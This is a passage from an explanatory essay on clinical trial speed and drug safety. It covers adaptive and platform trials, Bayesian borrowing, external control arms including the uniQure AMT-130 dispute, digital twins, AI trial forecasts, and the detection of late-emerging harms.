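The adaptive option to stop early did not speed up the trial, because the dexamethasone group closed when it reached its planned 2,000 patients. On 28 May the committee had seen a 14% reduction in deaths with a p-value of 0.0098, which would count as significant in an ordinary trial with one analysis. But it would not recommend stopping for benefit unless the difference was at least 3 to 3.5 standard errors, and the observed difference was about 2.6. The committee calculated that with this threshold, even 20 interim analyses would barely raise the risk of a false positive. The interim data also suggested that dexamethasone harmed patients who did not need oxygen, so the committee wanted complete follow-up.

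The platform probably delayed the dexamethasone result slightly, because patients were split among four treatments and usual care. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that, of the 9,355 people who could have received dexamethasone by 8 June, 6,425 were in the comparison of dexamethasone with usual care. A trial of dexamethasone alone would have reached that number sooner. But RECOVERY also showed by 5 June that hydroxychloroquine, which the US had authorised for emergency use, did not help. The investigators later avoided most of this splitting with a factorial design, which randomises the same patient separately for each of several treatments.

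Simple procedures saved a lot of time. Setup took ten days, compared with a recent UK average of 122 days for commercial trials. Hospital staff filled in one short follow-up form, and the investigators later obtained other data from national health records. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces this approach to ISIS-2, a heart attack trial from the 1980s that minimized work for busy hospitals. A conventional two-arm trial could use the same procedures.

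RECOVERY was also fast because of the disease it studied. At the first peak it enrolled more than 400 people a day, and about a quarter of its patients died within four weeks, so the dexamethasone comparison included 1,592 deaths. At the hip fracture rate in Merck's odanacatib trial, the same number of patients as in that comparison would have had about 32 hip fractures in a year.

*Additional consensus recommendations for conducting complex innovative trials of oncology agents* (Blagden, Yu and colleagues, 2022) lists four advantages that cancer trials usually lack: a sudden influx of patients with no proven treatment, staff reassigned from other work, existing drugs with known side effects, and a simple 28-day outcome. Blagden and colleagues still think cancer researchers could copy the short forms and electronic consent.

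### STAMPEDE

STAMPEDE, a platform trial with a slow outcome, began in 2005 and tested additions to standard hormone treatment in men with advanced prostate cancer. The researchers used signs that the cancer was progressing to decide which treatments to drop, and survival to decide which ones worked. In 2011 they stopped enrolling men to receive celecoxib because it showed too little benefit. Dropping a treatment can also be slow. STAMPEDE once took just over two months from freezing the data to confirming the decision, which Wason and colleagues call impressively quick.

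The first major survival result came in 2015, ten years after the trial began. Men who received docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug, in addition to standard treatment lived a median of 81 months, compared with 71 months on standard treatment alone. In November 2011 the trial added abiraterone, which blocks the production of male hormones. It enrolled 1,917 men for that comparison in a little over two years, and in June 2017 the researchers reported a hazard ratio for death of 0.63.

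LATITUDE, a conventional trial of abiraterone, reported at the same conference, a little over four years after it started enrolling in February 2013. STAMPEDE took more than five and a half years. The two analyses included similar numbers of deaths, 406 in LATITUDE and 446 in STAMPEDE. Deaths came faster in LATITUDE because it enrolled only men with high-risk cancer that had already spread, whereas about half of the STAMPEDE men had no detectable spread. LATITUDE also stopped at a planned interim analysis. One pair of trials cannot settle which design is quicker, but here choosing higher-risk patients seems to have mattered more than having a platform. STAMPEDE's advantage was that the same network of hospitals also tested docetaxel, celecoxib, radiotherapy and other treatments.

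### Shifting patients towards better treatments

A trial with response-adaptive randomisation usually starts by assigning patients equally among the treatments. As outcomes arrive, a computer estimates the probability that each treatment is the best and raises the odds that new patients will be randomly assigned to the more promising ones.

Assigning more patients to the treatment that seems to be working better can make a two-arm trial slower. With an 80:20 split instead of equal groups, a trial needs about 56% more patients or events, so the 630 events needed for a hazard ratio of 0.8 would become about 984. Fewer patients may receive the worse treatment, but future patients wait longer for the answer. Comparisons can also be biased if later patients are healthier and more of them receive the favoured drug, unless the analysis accounts for when patients joined. The assignment odds can't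 change before outcomes arrive. *A Bayesian adaptive design for biomarker trials with linked treatments* points out that with a six-month outcome, a trial that recruits everyone within six months cannot adapt.

The method makes more sense for sorting through many treatments. I-SPY 2 has used it this way since 2010 in women with high-risk early breast cancer, who take the drugs before surgery. About six months later, pathologists check whether any invasive cancer remains, which serves as a surrogate for whether the women will stay free of the disease. The trial adjusts the odds of being assigned each drug separately for different types of tumour, and no more than about 120 patients receive any one drug. A drug "graduates" if, for at least one type of tumour, it has at least an 85% predicted chance of success in a 300-patient phase 3 trial.

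Neratinib graduated from I-SPY 2 after 115 women had received it. In HER2-positive, hormone-receptor-negative tumours, the estimated rate of complete disappearance was 56%, against 33% in the control group. Veliparib combined with carboplatin graduated after 72 women had received it, with estimated rates of 51% against 26% in triple-negative tumours, which lack the three usual drug targets. A conventional trial of 634 women then tested carboplatin with and without veliparib. The cancer disappeared in 53% of those who received both drugs with standard chemotherapy, 58% of those who received carboplatin without veliparib, and 31% of those who received neither. The combination was effective, but veliparib appeared to add nothing to it.

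Pembrolizumab, an immune therapy, did better. It graduated after being tested in 69 women, whom I-SPY 2 enrolled in about a year. A phase 3 trial began in 2017, and the FDA approved the drug for early triple-negative cancer in July 2021, after the trial showed that it also reduced recurrences. I-SPY 2 can identify a promising drug with few patients, and can do so quickly because it measures the outcome at six months, but women still had to wait years while the larger trial ran.

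### Borrowing from earlier evidence

Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what researchers think before the trial and how sure they are. Combining the prior with the trial's data gives an updated distribution, called the posterior. If the prior includes results from earlier studies, the new trial is said to borrow from them and may need fewer patients.

Suppose 60% of adults respond to a drug, and a company wants to show that it beats the 30% response rate of the existing treatment in children. The company decides that the adult evidence is worth 20 children, of whom 12 responded. It then treats 20 real children. If *r* of them respond, the prior and posterior are

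Beta(12, 8) → Beta(12 + r, 8 + 20 − r)

The first number in each bracket is the number of responders and the second is the number of non-responders, so the posterior mean is (12 + r)/40. If 12 of the 20 children respond, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% range of about 45 to 75%. The children's results alone would give a range of 39 to 81%. The combined estimate is as precise as one from a 40-child trial, and if the company can find only two children a month, enrolling 20 fewer saves ten months.

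Now suppose the drug is no better in children than the existing treatment, and 6 of the 20 respond. The observed response rate in children is 30%, but the posterior average is 45%, and the calculated probability that the true rate exceeds 30% is 97.6%. If the company had set 97.5% as its standard for success, it would declare the drug effective. A drug with a true response rate of 30% would pass this test 58% of the time. An ordinary test without borrowing would require 11 responders, and the same drug would pass it less than 2% of the time.

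Statisticians can limit the errors that adult data introduce by giving those data less weight, or by using a method that reduces the weight automatically when the children's results disagree. Both approaches reduce the saving from using adult data. With only 20 children, it is also hard to tell real disagreement from chance.

The US FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a nonbinding draft issued in January, proposes how to use Bayesian methods to draw a trial's main conclusion about whether a drug is effective and safe. According to FDA's short summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the draft's examples include borrowing information from earlier trials and between groups of patients within a trial. The draft also covers how to choose the standard for success and how to evaluate a trial's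 operating characteristics, such as how often it would wrongly find a useless drug effective. The 58% in the example is the kind of problem this evaluation should reveal before any child enrols.

FDA expects the methods to be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where patients are scarce. Borrowing can also save the most time in these cases. It helps much less when patients are plentiful or the outcome takes a long time to appear. Pfizer and BioNTech used a Bayesian analysis in their COVID-19 vaccine trial, but with a weak prior, so borrowing does not explain the trial's speed.

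### Do adaptive trials finish sooner?

There seems to be no good systematic comparison of how long adaptive and conventional trials take to answer similar questions. The nearest evidence is about size. *Adaptive designs were primarily used but inadequately reported in early phase drug trials* surveyed 108 trials and found that 47% enrolled fewer patients than planned and 23% enrolled more. A smaller trial usually finishes recruiting sooner, but some of these trials may have ended up small because recruitment fell short.

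*A systematic review of randomised controlled trials with adaptive and traditional group sequential designs* (Zhang and Saju, 2023) examined how heart researchers use and report these designs, not the savings they produce. Wason and colleagues knew of no systematic study of how quickly researchers complete interim analyses. Most published estimates of savings come from simulations, which often assume that outcomes are available immediately.

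A fair comparison of adaptive and conventional trials would have to match them by disease, outcome and patients' risk, and count the months spent designing them. Adaptive trials need more planning because researchers have to simulate the adaptation rules and get regulators to accept them before anyone enrols. The comparison would also have to include adaptive trials that ran to their maximum size, which attract less attention than those that stopped early.

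## External controls, digital twins and prognostic models

A platform trial needs fewer patients because several drugs share one control group. A trial with an external control arm, also called a synthetic control arm, may need no control group of its own. Everyone who joins can receive the treatment, and researchers compare them with similar patients outside the trial.

### Building the comparison

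Researchers first choose a source of data, such as a disease registry, hospital records or the control group of an earlier trial. The source must record the same outcome as the new trial, on a similar schedule, along with the characteristics that affect how fast patients get worse. Researchers then apply the new trial's entry rules to the patients in that source.

Those who remain will still differ from the treated patients. They may be older, for example, or have had the disease for longer. To correct for this, researchers estimate each person's propensity score, the probability that someone with recorded characteristics *x* belongs to the treated group:

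e(x) = P(treated | x)

Researchers can match each treated patient with one or more outside patients who have similar scores, or they can keep all the outside patients and weight each one by e/(1 − e), where e is the patient's score. An outside patient with a score of 0.5 counts as one patient, while one with a score of 0.1, who looks little like the treated patients, counts as one ninth of a patient.

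Follow-up also has to start at a comparable point for both groups. For treated patients, it starts on the day they receive the treatment. Outside patients have no treatment day, so researchers usually start from a visit at which the person would have qualified for the trial. They can then compare outcomes over the same length of time.

### How a useless drug can look effective

Suppose a disease kills half of the remaining patients every year, so 25% are alive two years after diagnosis. Patients in a trial start taking an ineffective new drug six months after diagnosis. If researchers count survival from diagnosis, the treated group will have no deaths in the first six months, because anyone who died then never received the drug. About 35% of the treated group will be alive at two years, compared with 25% of the external controls. This error is called immortal time bias. Researchers can avoid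 it by counting survival from six months after diagnosis in both groups and leaving out controls who had already died.

Errors caused by unrecorded differences between patients are harder to fix. Suppose fit patients have a 40% chance of surviving two years and frail patients have a 10% chance. The registry contains equal numbers of each but does not record fitness, so its overall survival rate is 25%. If 80% of the trial's patients are fit because the treatment involves surgery, 34% of the trial's patients will survive two years even if the treatment is useless. Matching on age and sex may leave most of that nine-point gap in place.

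Care may also have improved since the registry's patients were treated. If better nursing has raised two-year survival from 25% to 30%, a comparison with the old records will add those five percentage points to the drug's apparent effect.

A bigger registry would make these wrong estimates more precise without correcting them. External controls are most convincing when untreated patients follow a predictable course and the effect is too large for such errors to explain. In the first trial of a gene therapy for severe spinal muscular atrophy, all 15 infants were alive without permanent ventilation at 20 months of age, compared with 8% in a historical group. The FDA approved the therapy in 2019.

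### What external controls save

A trial that takes 18 months to enrol patients and follows each of them for 36 months lasts 54 months. If it does not need a control group and patients join at the same rate, enrolment takes nine months and the trial lasts 45 months, which is 17% shorter. If the outcome took only six months to appear, removing the control group would shorten the trial from 24 months to 15.

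In principle a company could enrol even fewer people. With *n* patients in each group, the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/n + 1/n. If the outside group is very large, its term almost disappears, and n/2 treated patients give the same precision as two groups of n. Enrolment would then take 4.5 months and the whole trial would take 40.5 months. The trial could not take less than 36 months, however large the registry, because the treated patients still have to reach the endpoint.

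### AMT-130 for Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited disorder that gradually destroys movement, thinking and independence. The company uniQure developed AMT-130, a gene therapy that surgeons inject once into the brain to reduce production of the protein that causes the disease.

In the US study, 16 patients received AMT-130 and 10 had sham surgery. For the first year, patients did not know which they had received. A European study treated another 13 patients without a control group. For longer-term results, uniQure took its controls from Enroll-HD, an observational study of people with Huntington's disease. uniQure (2025) announced in September that the high dose had slowed decline by 75% over three years, as measured by a composite score of movement, thinking and daily function. The comparison included 12 treated patients and 940 matched controls.

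The company expected to apply for approval in early 2026, but in November 2025 the FDA told uniQure that it no longer considered the data adequate as the main evidence. In Huntington's Disease News' *uniQure's plan for AMT-130 approval hits snag at FDA*, the company's chief executive called this a drastic change from guidance a year earlier, which said that such a comparison "may serve" as the primary basis for an application. A senior FDA official denied in March 2026 that the agency had ever agreed to accept such a comparison, according to BioSpace's *FDA Official Fires Back at UniQure, Doubles Down on Sham-Controlled Trial*. Both accounts could be partly true, since "may serve" did not commit the FDA to accepting it.

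By then the FDA wanted a new randomised trial with sham surgery. Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA rejects uniQure Huntington's gene therapy AMT-130, demands randomised trial* reports two of the official's objections. The first is that people in a registry cannot have a placebo effect, because they know they have not been treated. The second is that at 12 months the comparison with sham surgery showed no benefit, although the comparison with outside patients showed one.

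The second objection is serious. If the sham patients did better than the registry patients, a placebo effect or unmeasured differences in severity could explain part of AMT-130's apparent benefit. But *The road ahead for uniQure* (2026), published on HDBuzz, a news site written by Huntington's researchers, points out that the sham comparison was very small and that uniQure had designed that part of the study to test safety. The external controls lost about half a point a year, so even a 75% slowing would save only about 0.4 points after one year. A trial with ten sham patients could easily miss a difference that small.

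In June the FDA changed its position again. uniQure (2026) announced that the agency would accept the three-year analysis, whose data had not changed since March, as the primary basis for an application for accelerated approval. The FDA's leadership also changed during the year. BioSpace's *UniQure snags May Day decision date for Huntington's gene therapy* notes that commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the centre that reviews gene therapies, have both left. It is unclear whether their departures affected the decision.

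The company applied on 2 September and released four-year results later that month.

| Analysis of high-dose patients | Treated patients | Points lost, treated | Points lost, controls | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years, original controls | 12 | 0.38 | 1.52 | 75% (p = 0.003) |
| Three years, updated controls | 15 | 0.28 | 1.39 | 80% (p = 0.005) |
| Four years, updated controls | 12 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 44% (p = 0.144) |

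The four-year difference was no longer statistically significant. uniQure (2026) argues that the updated controls understate the benefit, because 53% of their data were missing by year four and the people who dropped out had been declining faster. When the company used the earlier version of the controls, the estimated slowing rose to 53.5%, with a p-value of 0.041. The company chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight, but it shows that the finding depends on the registry version.

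Missing controls cannot explain the treated patients' own decline. If the 12 people in the first and last rows are the same, they lost about half a point in the fourth year, roughly as much as the original controls lost in each of the first three years. The therapy may have delayed the decline without continuing to slow it, or the change may be due to chance in such a small group.

Other results are more encouraging. On a scale of everyday function, the estimated slowing at four years was 61%. High-dose patients also lost about one point less than low-dose patients on the composite score. A placebo effect is unlikely to explain that difference, because both groups had the real surgery. But the low-dose patients lost 1.94 points, more than the controls matched to the high-dose group. This suggests either that the groups differed from the start or that results from 12 people are very noisy.

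As of November 2026, the FDA has accepted the application and aims to decide by 1 May 2027. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* stresses that the agency has not concluded that the therapy works. The FDA may ask outside experts to discuss the evidence in public before it decides.

The confirmatory trial will randomise about 200 people, two-thirds to AMT-130 and the rest to standard care, and measure everyday function after 36 months (uniQure (2026)). Randomisation should deal with differences in severity, but without sham surgery patients will know whether they were treated, so the trial will not fully answer the objection about placebo effects. The FDA had also said that the trial should be well under way, and potentially fully enrolled, by the time of approval, according to uniQure (2026). Screening is due to start only at the end of 2026, so full enrolment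 by May looks unlikely.

If the FDA approves AMT-130 in May, patients could receive it at least two and a half years before the confirmatory trial produces results, because the FDA would have accepted the external comparison before a randomised trial had finished. The external comparison did not shorten the three years of follow-up, and the dispute with the FDA delayed the application by at least five months.

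### Digital twins

Researchers can also use outside patients' data without giving up randomisation. They train a model on the records of untreated patients, then use it to predict how each person in a new trial would do without the treatment. Companies that sell these predictions call them digital twins. The statistical method is prognostic covariate adjustment, which adds the prediction *M* to the usual analysis:

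Y = a + bZ + cM + error

*Y* is the patient's outcome, *Z* is 1 for treated patients and 0 for controls, and *b* is the estimated treatment effect. Some patients decline faster than others even when they receive the same treatment. By adjusting for the part of this variation that the model predicted, researchers can estimate the drug's effect more precisely.

If the predictions explain a share R² of the variation in outcomes, the variance of the estimate and the number of patients needed both fall by about that share. With an R² of 0.2, a 400-person trial would need about 320. A poor model reduces the number of patients needed only slightly, but it does not create a false benefit as a poor external control arm can, because patients are still randomly assigned to treatment.

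Statisticians have long adjusted for age and initial symptom scores, so a digital twin helps only to the extent that it predicts outcomes better than they do. The simple formula applies to outcomes such as test scores, but not directly to event-driven trials.

In a 2022 opinion, the European Medicines Agency endorsed one version of the method, Unlearn's PROCOVA, for phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes. The FDA's 2023 guidance on covariate adjustment allows the same general approach if the sponsor specifies its analysis in advance. Both apply to randomised trials, and neither lets a sponsor replace its control group with predicted patients.

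The estimated savings so far are modest. Researchers tested Unlearn's predictions on a completed phase 2 trial of tilavonemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. The predictions correlated only weakly with patients' actual decline over 96 weeks, at about 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers estimated that, with these predictions, the trial could have enrolled 9 to 15% fewer patients overall or used a control group 17 to 26% smaller. In the 54-month example, enrolling 15% fewer people would save less than three months.

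### Choosing patients with a prognostic model

A model that predicts decline can also help researchers decide whom to enrol. The AMARANTH trial tested lanabecestat, which blocks an enzyme involved in making amyloid, in more than 2,000 people with early Alzheimer's disease. Its sponsors stopped it in 2018 because the drug was unlikely to help. Researchers at Cambridge later used an AI model to divide the participants into slow and fast progressors. The University of Cambridge's *AI can accelerate search for more effective Alzheimer's medicines* reports that the drug reduced amyloid in both groups, but that symptoms changed only in early-stage slow progressors, whose decline was an estimated 46% slower than with a placebo.

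The researchers calculated from these results that a trial enrolling only people like those who had benefited would need 82 patients per group, compared with 762 without selection. The required number falls with the square of the effect, so this ninefold reduction means the effect in the selected patients was about three times as large relative to the variation between them.

That effect may well be an overestimate, since the researchers found it in a subgroup of a failed trial. If the true effect is half as large, a trial would need about 330 patients per group, not 82. Verubecestat and atabecestat, which block the same enzyme as lanabecestat, made patients' thinking slightly worse, so there is also reason to doubt that lanabecestat helps anyone. Although the Cambridge team had less freedom to define the groups in a way that favoured the drug because it trained its model on people outside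 AMARANTH, only a new trial that classifies patients before randomising them can show whether the benefit is real.

Even if it is, a smaller trial may not be much faster. Hospitals would have to screen many people to find eligible ones, and the treatment would still need time to change their symptoms. Slow progressors could even need longer follow-up, because there is less decline to prevent each year.

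### Forecasting the result before the trial

Some companies now simulate entire trials. In the Reuters article *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*, Beasley (2026) reports that the Danish start-up BioinvestGPT gave the news agency its forecasts in July, before the results were known, and that five of the first six were correct. It predicted that del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, would bring no significant benefit. Novartis had expected annual sales of up to $5 billion, but the drug's late-stage trial failed.

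BioinvestGPT deserves credit for making its forecasts in advance, including at least one that went against expectations. Still, someone flipping a coin would get at least five out of six right 11% of the time. Predicting failure every time would have got four right, if the weak benefit that BioinvestGPT forecast for the heart drug Wainua counts as a failure. The 95% confidence interval for the company's true accuracy runs from 36% to almost 100%. It would take about 40 independent forecasts to reliably tell a forecaster who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, and the trials would have to be a fair sample, not ones the company felt sure about.

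BioinvestGPT's one mistake was predicting success for pelacarsen, a drug that lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol. The drug did not reduce heart attacks and strokes. The company's co-founder said the simulation had got the mechanism wrong because it ignored inherited differences in the particle's size. A simulation can miss anything that researchers have not yet learned or have left out of the model, and they often discover these gaps through trials.

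Reliable forecasts could still save years by steering companies away from drugs that will fail, but they would not replace the trial of a promising drug. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* argues that regulators should accept validated models where they can resolve a particular uncertainty, but should check them against patients' outcomes, not just against other models. Two lupus trials of Biogen's litifilimab and trials of Takeda's zasocitinib in two bowel diseases are expected to provide more such checks by the end of 2026. BioinvestGPT predicts that all these trials will fail, although two trials of the same drug are not independent tests of its forecasting.

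## Late-emerging harms and the length of safety follow-up

A company that can show quickly that its drug works still has to find out whether the drug is safe. Researchers need many patients to see even one case of a rare harm, and they need time to see harms that appear late. More money can pay for more patients, but it can't make a late harm appear sooner.

### The rule of three

Suppose *n* patients take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect. The true risk may still be above zero. If each patient's risk is *p*, the chance that all *n* escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the risk at which that chance falls to 5%:

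(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

p ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 patients has a particular side effect, the risk could still be as high as 1%. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends to every practising surgeon. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients, ten times the upper end of the range the FDA describes as usual for phase 3 trials.

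The rule suits side effects that hardly ever occur without the drug. Heart attacks happen anyway, so researchers have to compare two groups. If a drug raises the rate from 1% a year to 1.2%, Schoenfeld's formula shows that they need about 945 heart attacks for 80% power, which takes about 86,000 person-years of follow-up.

### Why more patients cannot reveal a late harm

Let F(*t*) be the share of users whom the drug has harmed by time *t*. Among *n* users, the expected number of cases by then is

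n × F(t)

If the harm never appears in the first year, F(1) is zero, and so is the expected number of cases, however large *n* is.

Suppose a drug causes cancer in 1% of users, always during the third year. A company that follows a million people for one year will find no cases. The rule of three then correctly puts the first-year risk below 3 in a million, but this bound doesn't apply to the third year. Following just 300 people for three years would give the company a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

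As with prostate cancer screening, a large total of person-years can hide this problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises that when a trial is said to have found no serious harms, readers should ask both how many patients it included and how long it followed them.

### DES and natalizumab

From the 1940s, doctors gave diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. A trial published in 1953 found that it didn't work, but many doctors kept prescribing it. In 1971, doctors in Boston described eight young women with a rare vaginal cancer. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them, compared with none of the mothers of 32 similar women without the cancer. Eight patients were enough to reveal the link because this cancer was almost unknown at their age.

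About 1 in 1,000 daughters exposed to DES developed the cancer, typically around age 20. Roughly 800 women took DES in the 1953 trial, so they probably had about 400 daughters. Even if the researchers had followed all of these daughters for 20 years, they would have had about a two in three chance of finding no cases.

Natalizumab, a monthly infusion for multiple sclerosis, keeps immune cells out of the brain. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in November 2004, based on the first year of two-year trials. Three months later the companies suspended sales because two trial participants had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that is often fatal or disabling. Both had taken the drug for more than two years. Researchers then reviewed earlier cases and found a third patient, whose doctors had mistaken the infection for a brain tumour.

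Three cases of PML occurred among about 3,100 people who had taken natalizumab for an average of 18 months, or about 1 in 1,000. The drug returned to the market in 2006 with compulsory monitoring. By early 2012, 212 of about 100,000 users had developed PML, roughly twice the earlier rate, partly because the risk rises with the length of treatment.

### Blood cancers after gene therapy

In trials that began in Paris and London around 2000, doctors treated 20 infants with a severe inherited immune deficiency by using a virus to insert a working gene into their blood stem cells. Five of the children developed leukaemia, and one of them died. The virus had inserted the gene near others that can cause cancer and switched them on. The leukaemias appeared two to six years after treatment, so a single year of follow-up would have missed a harm that affected one child in four.

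Researchers then designed viruses that were less likely to switch on neighbouring genes. The gene therapy Skysona uses one of these to treat boys with cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the brain. When the FDA approved it in September 2022, three of the 67 boys in its trials had developed blood cancers. The number reached seven by October 2024 and ten, or 15%, by the summer of 2025. Doctors found the extra cases by following the same 67 boys for longer. BioSpace's *Bluebird's Gene Therapy Skysona Under FDA Safety Probe for Hematologic Malignancies* reports diagnoses from 14 to 92 months after treatment. In 2025 the FDA restricted Skysona to boys without a matched stem cell donor.

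The evidence on CAR-T therapy is more reassuring. Doctors add a gene to a patient's own T cells, a type of immune cell, so that the cells attack a cancer. The FDA reported in 2023 that 22 treated patients had developed new cancers of the T cells themselves. Thomasy's *Study Confirms Safety of Genetically Modified T Cells* describes how Carl June and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania then reviewed 783 patients from 38 trials. They found one such cancer, and its cells did not contain the added gene. June thinks that earlier chemotherapy causes most of the second cancers, and that patients now live long enough to develop them.

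But even if the therapy caused no T-cell cancers among the 783 patients, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 260 by the rule of three. The FDA's 22 cases came from more than 27,000 treatments, or about 1 in 1,200, and a study of this size would probably miss a risk that small. Half of the 783 patients had also been followed for less than 19 months. In three of the FDA's cases, laboratories did find the added gene in the cancer cells, so the treatment may occasionally contribute to these cancers.

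### What regulators require before approval

*Population Exposure* (1995) sets the standard for drugs that people take long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening. It was issued by the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. The table below lists the recommended numbers, and its last column applies the rule of three.

| Time on the drug | Patients | Highest risk compatible with no cases |
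|---|---|---|
| Any length | About 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| Six months | 300 to 600 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| One year | 100 | 1 in 33 |

Before a drug is approved, ICH does not expect companies to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. It justifies the short follow-up it asks for by noting that most side effects first appear within a few months, though it admits that the evidence on timing is incomplete. Of 84 drugs for long-term use that European regulators approved between 2000 and 2010, 17 did not meet ICH's minimum of 100 patients treated for a full year.

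The guideline calls for more patients or longer follow-up if animal studies or similar drugs suggest a late harm. More patients may also be needed if the benefit is small, if the users are healthy, or if the evidence of benefit comes from a surrogate endpoint. Using a surrogate endpoint to shorten an efficacy trial can therefore make a larger safety study necessary, which would use up some of the time saved.

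Animal studies are meant to reveal late cancers sooner. Rats live only two or three years, so a company can give them a drug for most of their lives and count the tumours after two years. Since 2022 companies have been able to propose skipping this study. ICH (2022) lists the evidence they should use instead, including how the drug's target works, human genetics, signs of DNA damage, hormonal effects, and changes in rats' tissues after six months. If this evidence already shows that the drug is likely or unlikely to cause cancer in people, the rat study would add little. A mouse study is usually still needed, but it can use a genetically altered strain that develops tumours within about six months.

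Regulators tested this approach on 45 drugs by making predictions before they saw the rat results. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (2024) concludes that about 27% of the rat studies were avoidable, counting only cases where every regulator and the company agreed. At least one regulator accepted that 12 of the drugs were unlikely to cause cancer in either rats or people, but one of the 12 caused uterine tumours in rats. The six-month study had shown enlarged uteruses, but neither the company nor the regulators had recognised this as a warning.

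FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) lists wider use of this approach as an achievement and says it can replace studies that use more than 1,000 animals per drug. But the approach may not save two years of development. Companies usually run the rat study alongside human trials, so the study may not be on the critical path.

### What emerges after approval

The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals include fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Many harms therefore become known only after a drug is on sale.

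Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, examined all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety announcements. Of the 222 drugs, 71 (32%) had at least one of these events. There were 61 boxed warnings, 59 announcements and three withdrawals. For the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and a quarter of them had their first event more than six years after approval.

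That delay is longer than the biological latency because it also includes the time it takes for enough people to use the drug, for doctors to suspect a connection, and for the FDA to decide what to do. Better monitoring could shorten these parts, but not the biological latency.

Events were about twice as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval as for other drugs, after adjustment for other characteristics. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as those with longer reviews, perhaps because reviewers had few questions about them. The higher rate after accelerated approval may also be partly due to the kinds of drugs that qualify.

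More recent figures cover only cancer drugs. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of 52 drugs (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the list of warnings, so the 69% is not comparable with the earlier 32%. Six drugs received new boxed warnings and two left the market for safety reasons. Among the 13 drugs whose required follow-up trials included a safety analysis, 12 had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. This could be because researchers find more harms when they look for them, or because the FDA asked for safety analyses of the drugs it was most worried about.

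*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning or leaving the market within 25 years, and that only half of the new warnings come within the first seven years.

### Predicting harm instead of waiting

A company that understands how a drug could cause harm may be able to test for that harm in the laboratory. In 2006, six healthy volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody that had caused no problems in monkeys at up to 500 times the planned human dose. All six had life-threatening immune reactions. The FDA explains that the antibody's target works differently in people and monkeys, and that tests on human blood cells can now predict such reactions. But TGN1412 harmed people almost immediately, whereas some harms build up over years. Laboratories usually keep human cells alive on a chip for days or weeks, so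 these slower harms may not appear unless researchers already know which early change to look for.

Genetics can provide decades of follow-up without a trial. Some people are born with a broken copy of the gene for PCSK9, a protein that raises cholesterol. In one long-running US study, about 85 Black participants with such a copy had 88% less coronary heart disease over 15 years and seemed otherwise healthy, which suggested that drugs that block PCSK9 would be safe in long-term use. By the rule of three, though, 85 carriers are too few to exclude a harm that affects 3.5% of people. Genetics helps more with late harms than with rare ones, unless the variant is common. It also can't be used to detect harms that come from the treatment itself rather than from its effect on the target, such as a virus inserting a gene in the wrong place.

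An early marker of harm works like a surrogate endpoint. In gene therapy, doctors can sequence blood cells to see where the new gene has inserted itself and whether the descendants of one cell are taking over. June and colleagues did this for 176 patients and found some insertions in or near cancer genes, but those cells showed no signs of cancer. Treating every such insertion as a warning would raise many false alarms.

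Natalizumab has a better marker. The virus that causes PML infects many people harmlessly, and a blood test can show who has antibodies to it. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 users without antibodies developed PML, compared with about 1 in 90 of those who had antibodies, had taken other immune-suppressing drugs and had used natalizumab for more than two years. Doctors can now steer people at high risk towards other drugs. But researchers could test the marker only after some patients had developed PML, using stored blood taken from 54 of them before they fell ill.

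### Moving the wait after approval

Mechanistic tests, genetics and early markers can shorten the wait when they work. Registries and staged release instead let a company sell the drug while the wait continues, and patients bear the remaining risk.

The FDA recommends up to 15 years of follow-up for gene therapies that insert genes permanently or edit them, but approval does not have to wait for it. Fifteen years covers every latency seen so far in the early leukaemia cases and with Skysona, whereas a five-year plan would have missed at least the case at 92 months.

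A registry records everyone who receives a treatment and what happens to them. Doctors' voluntary reports to regulators show that a harm has occurred, but not how many people took the drug or how many cases went unreported. Because a registry records both, it can reveal a harm after fewer cases, if patients stay in it. If a harm takes five years to appear, though, a registry still can't detect it two years after patients are treated.

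Staged release limits how many people take a drug before a late harm has had time to appear. Suppose a drug harms 1 user in 200 after exactly three years, and 50,000 people start it each year. By the time the first cases appear, 150,000 people will have taken it, and about 750 of them will be harmed. If the company treats only 2,000 people and waits three years, it should see about ten cases. But the other 148,000 people go without the drug for up to three years, and a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000 would probably not appear in a first group of 2,000.

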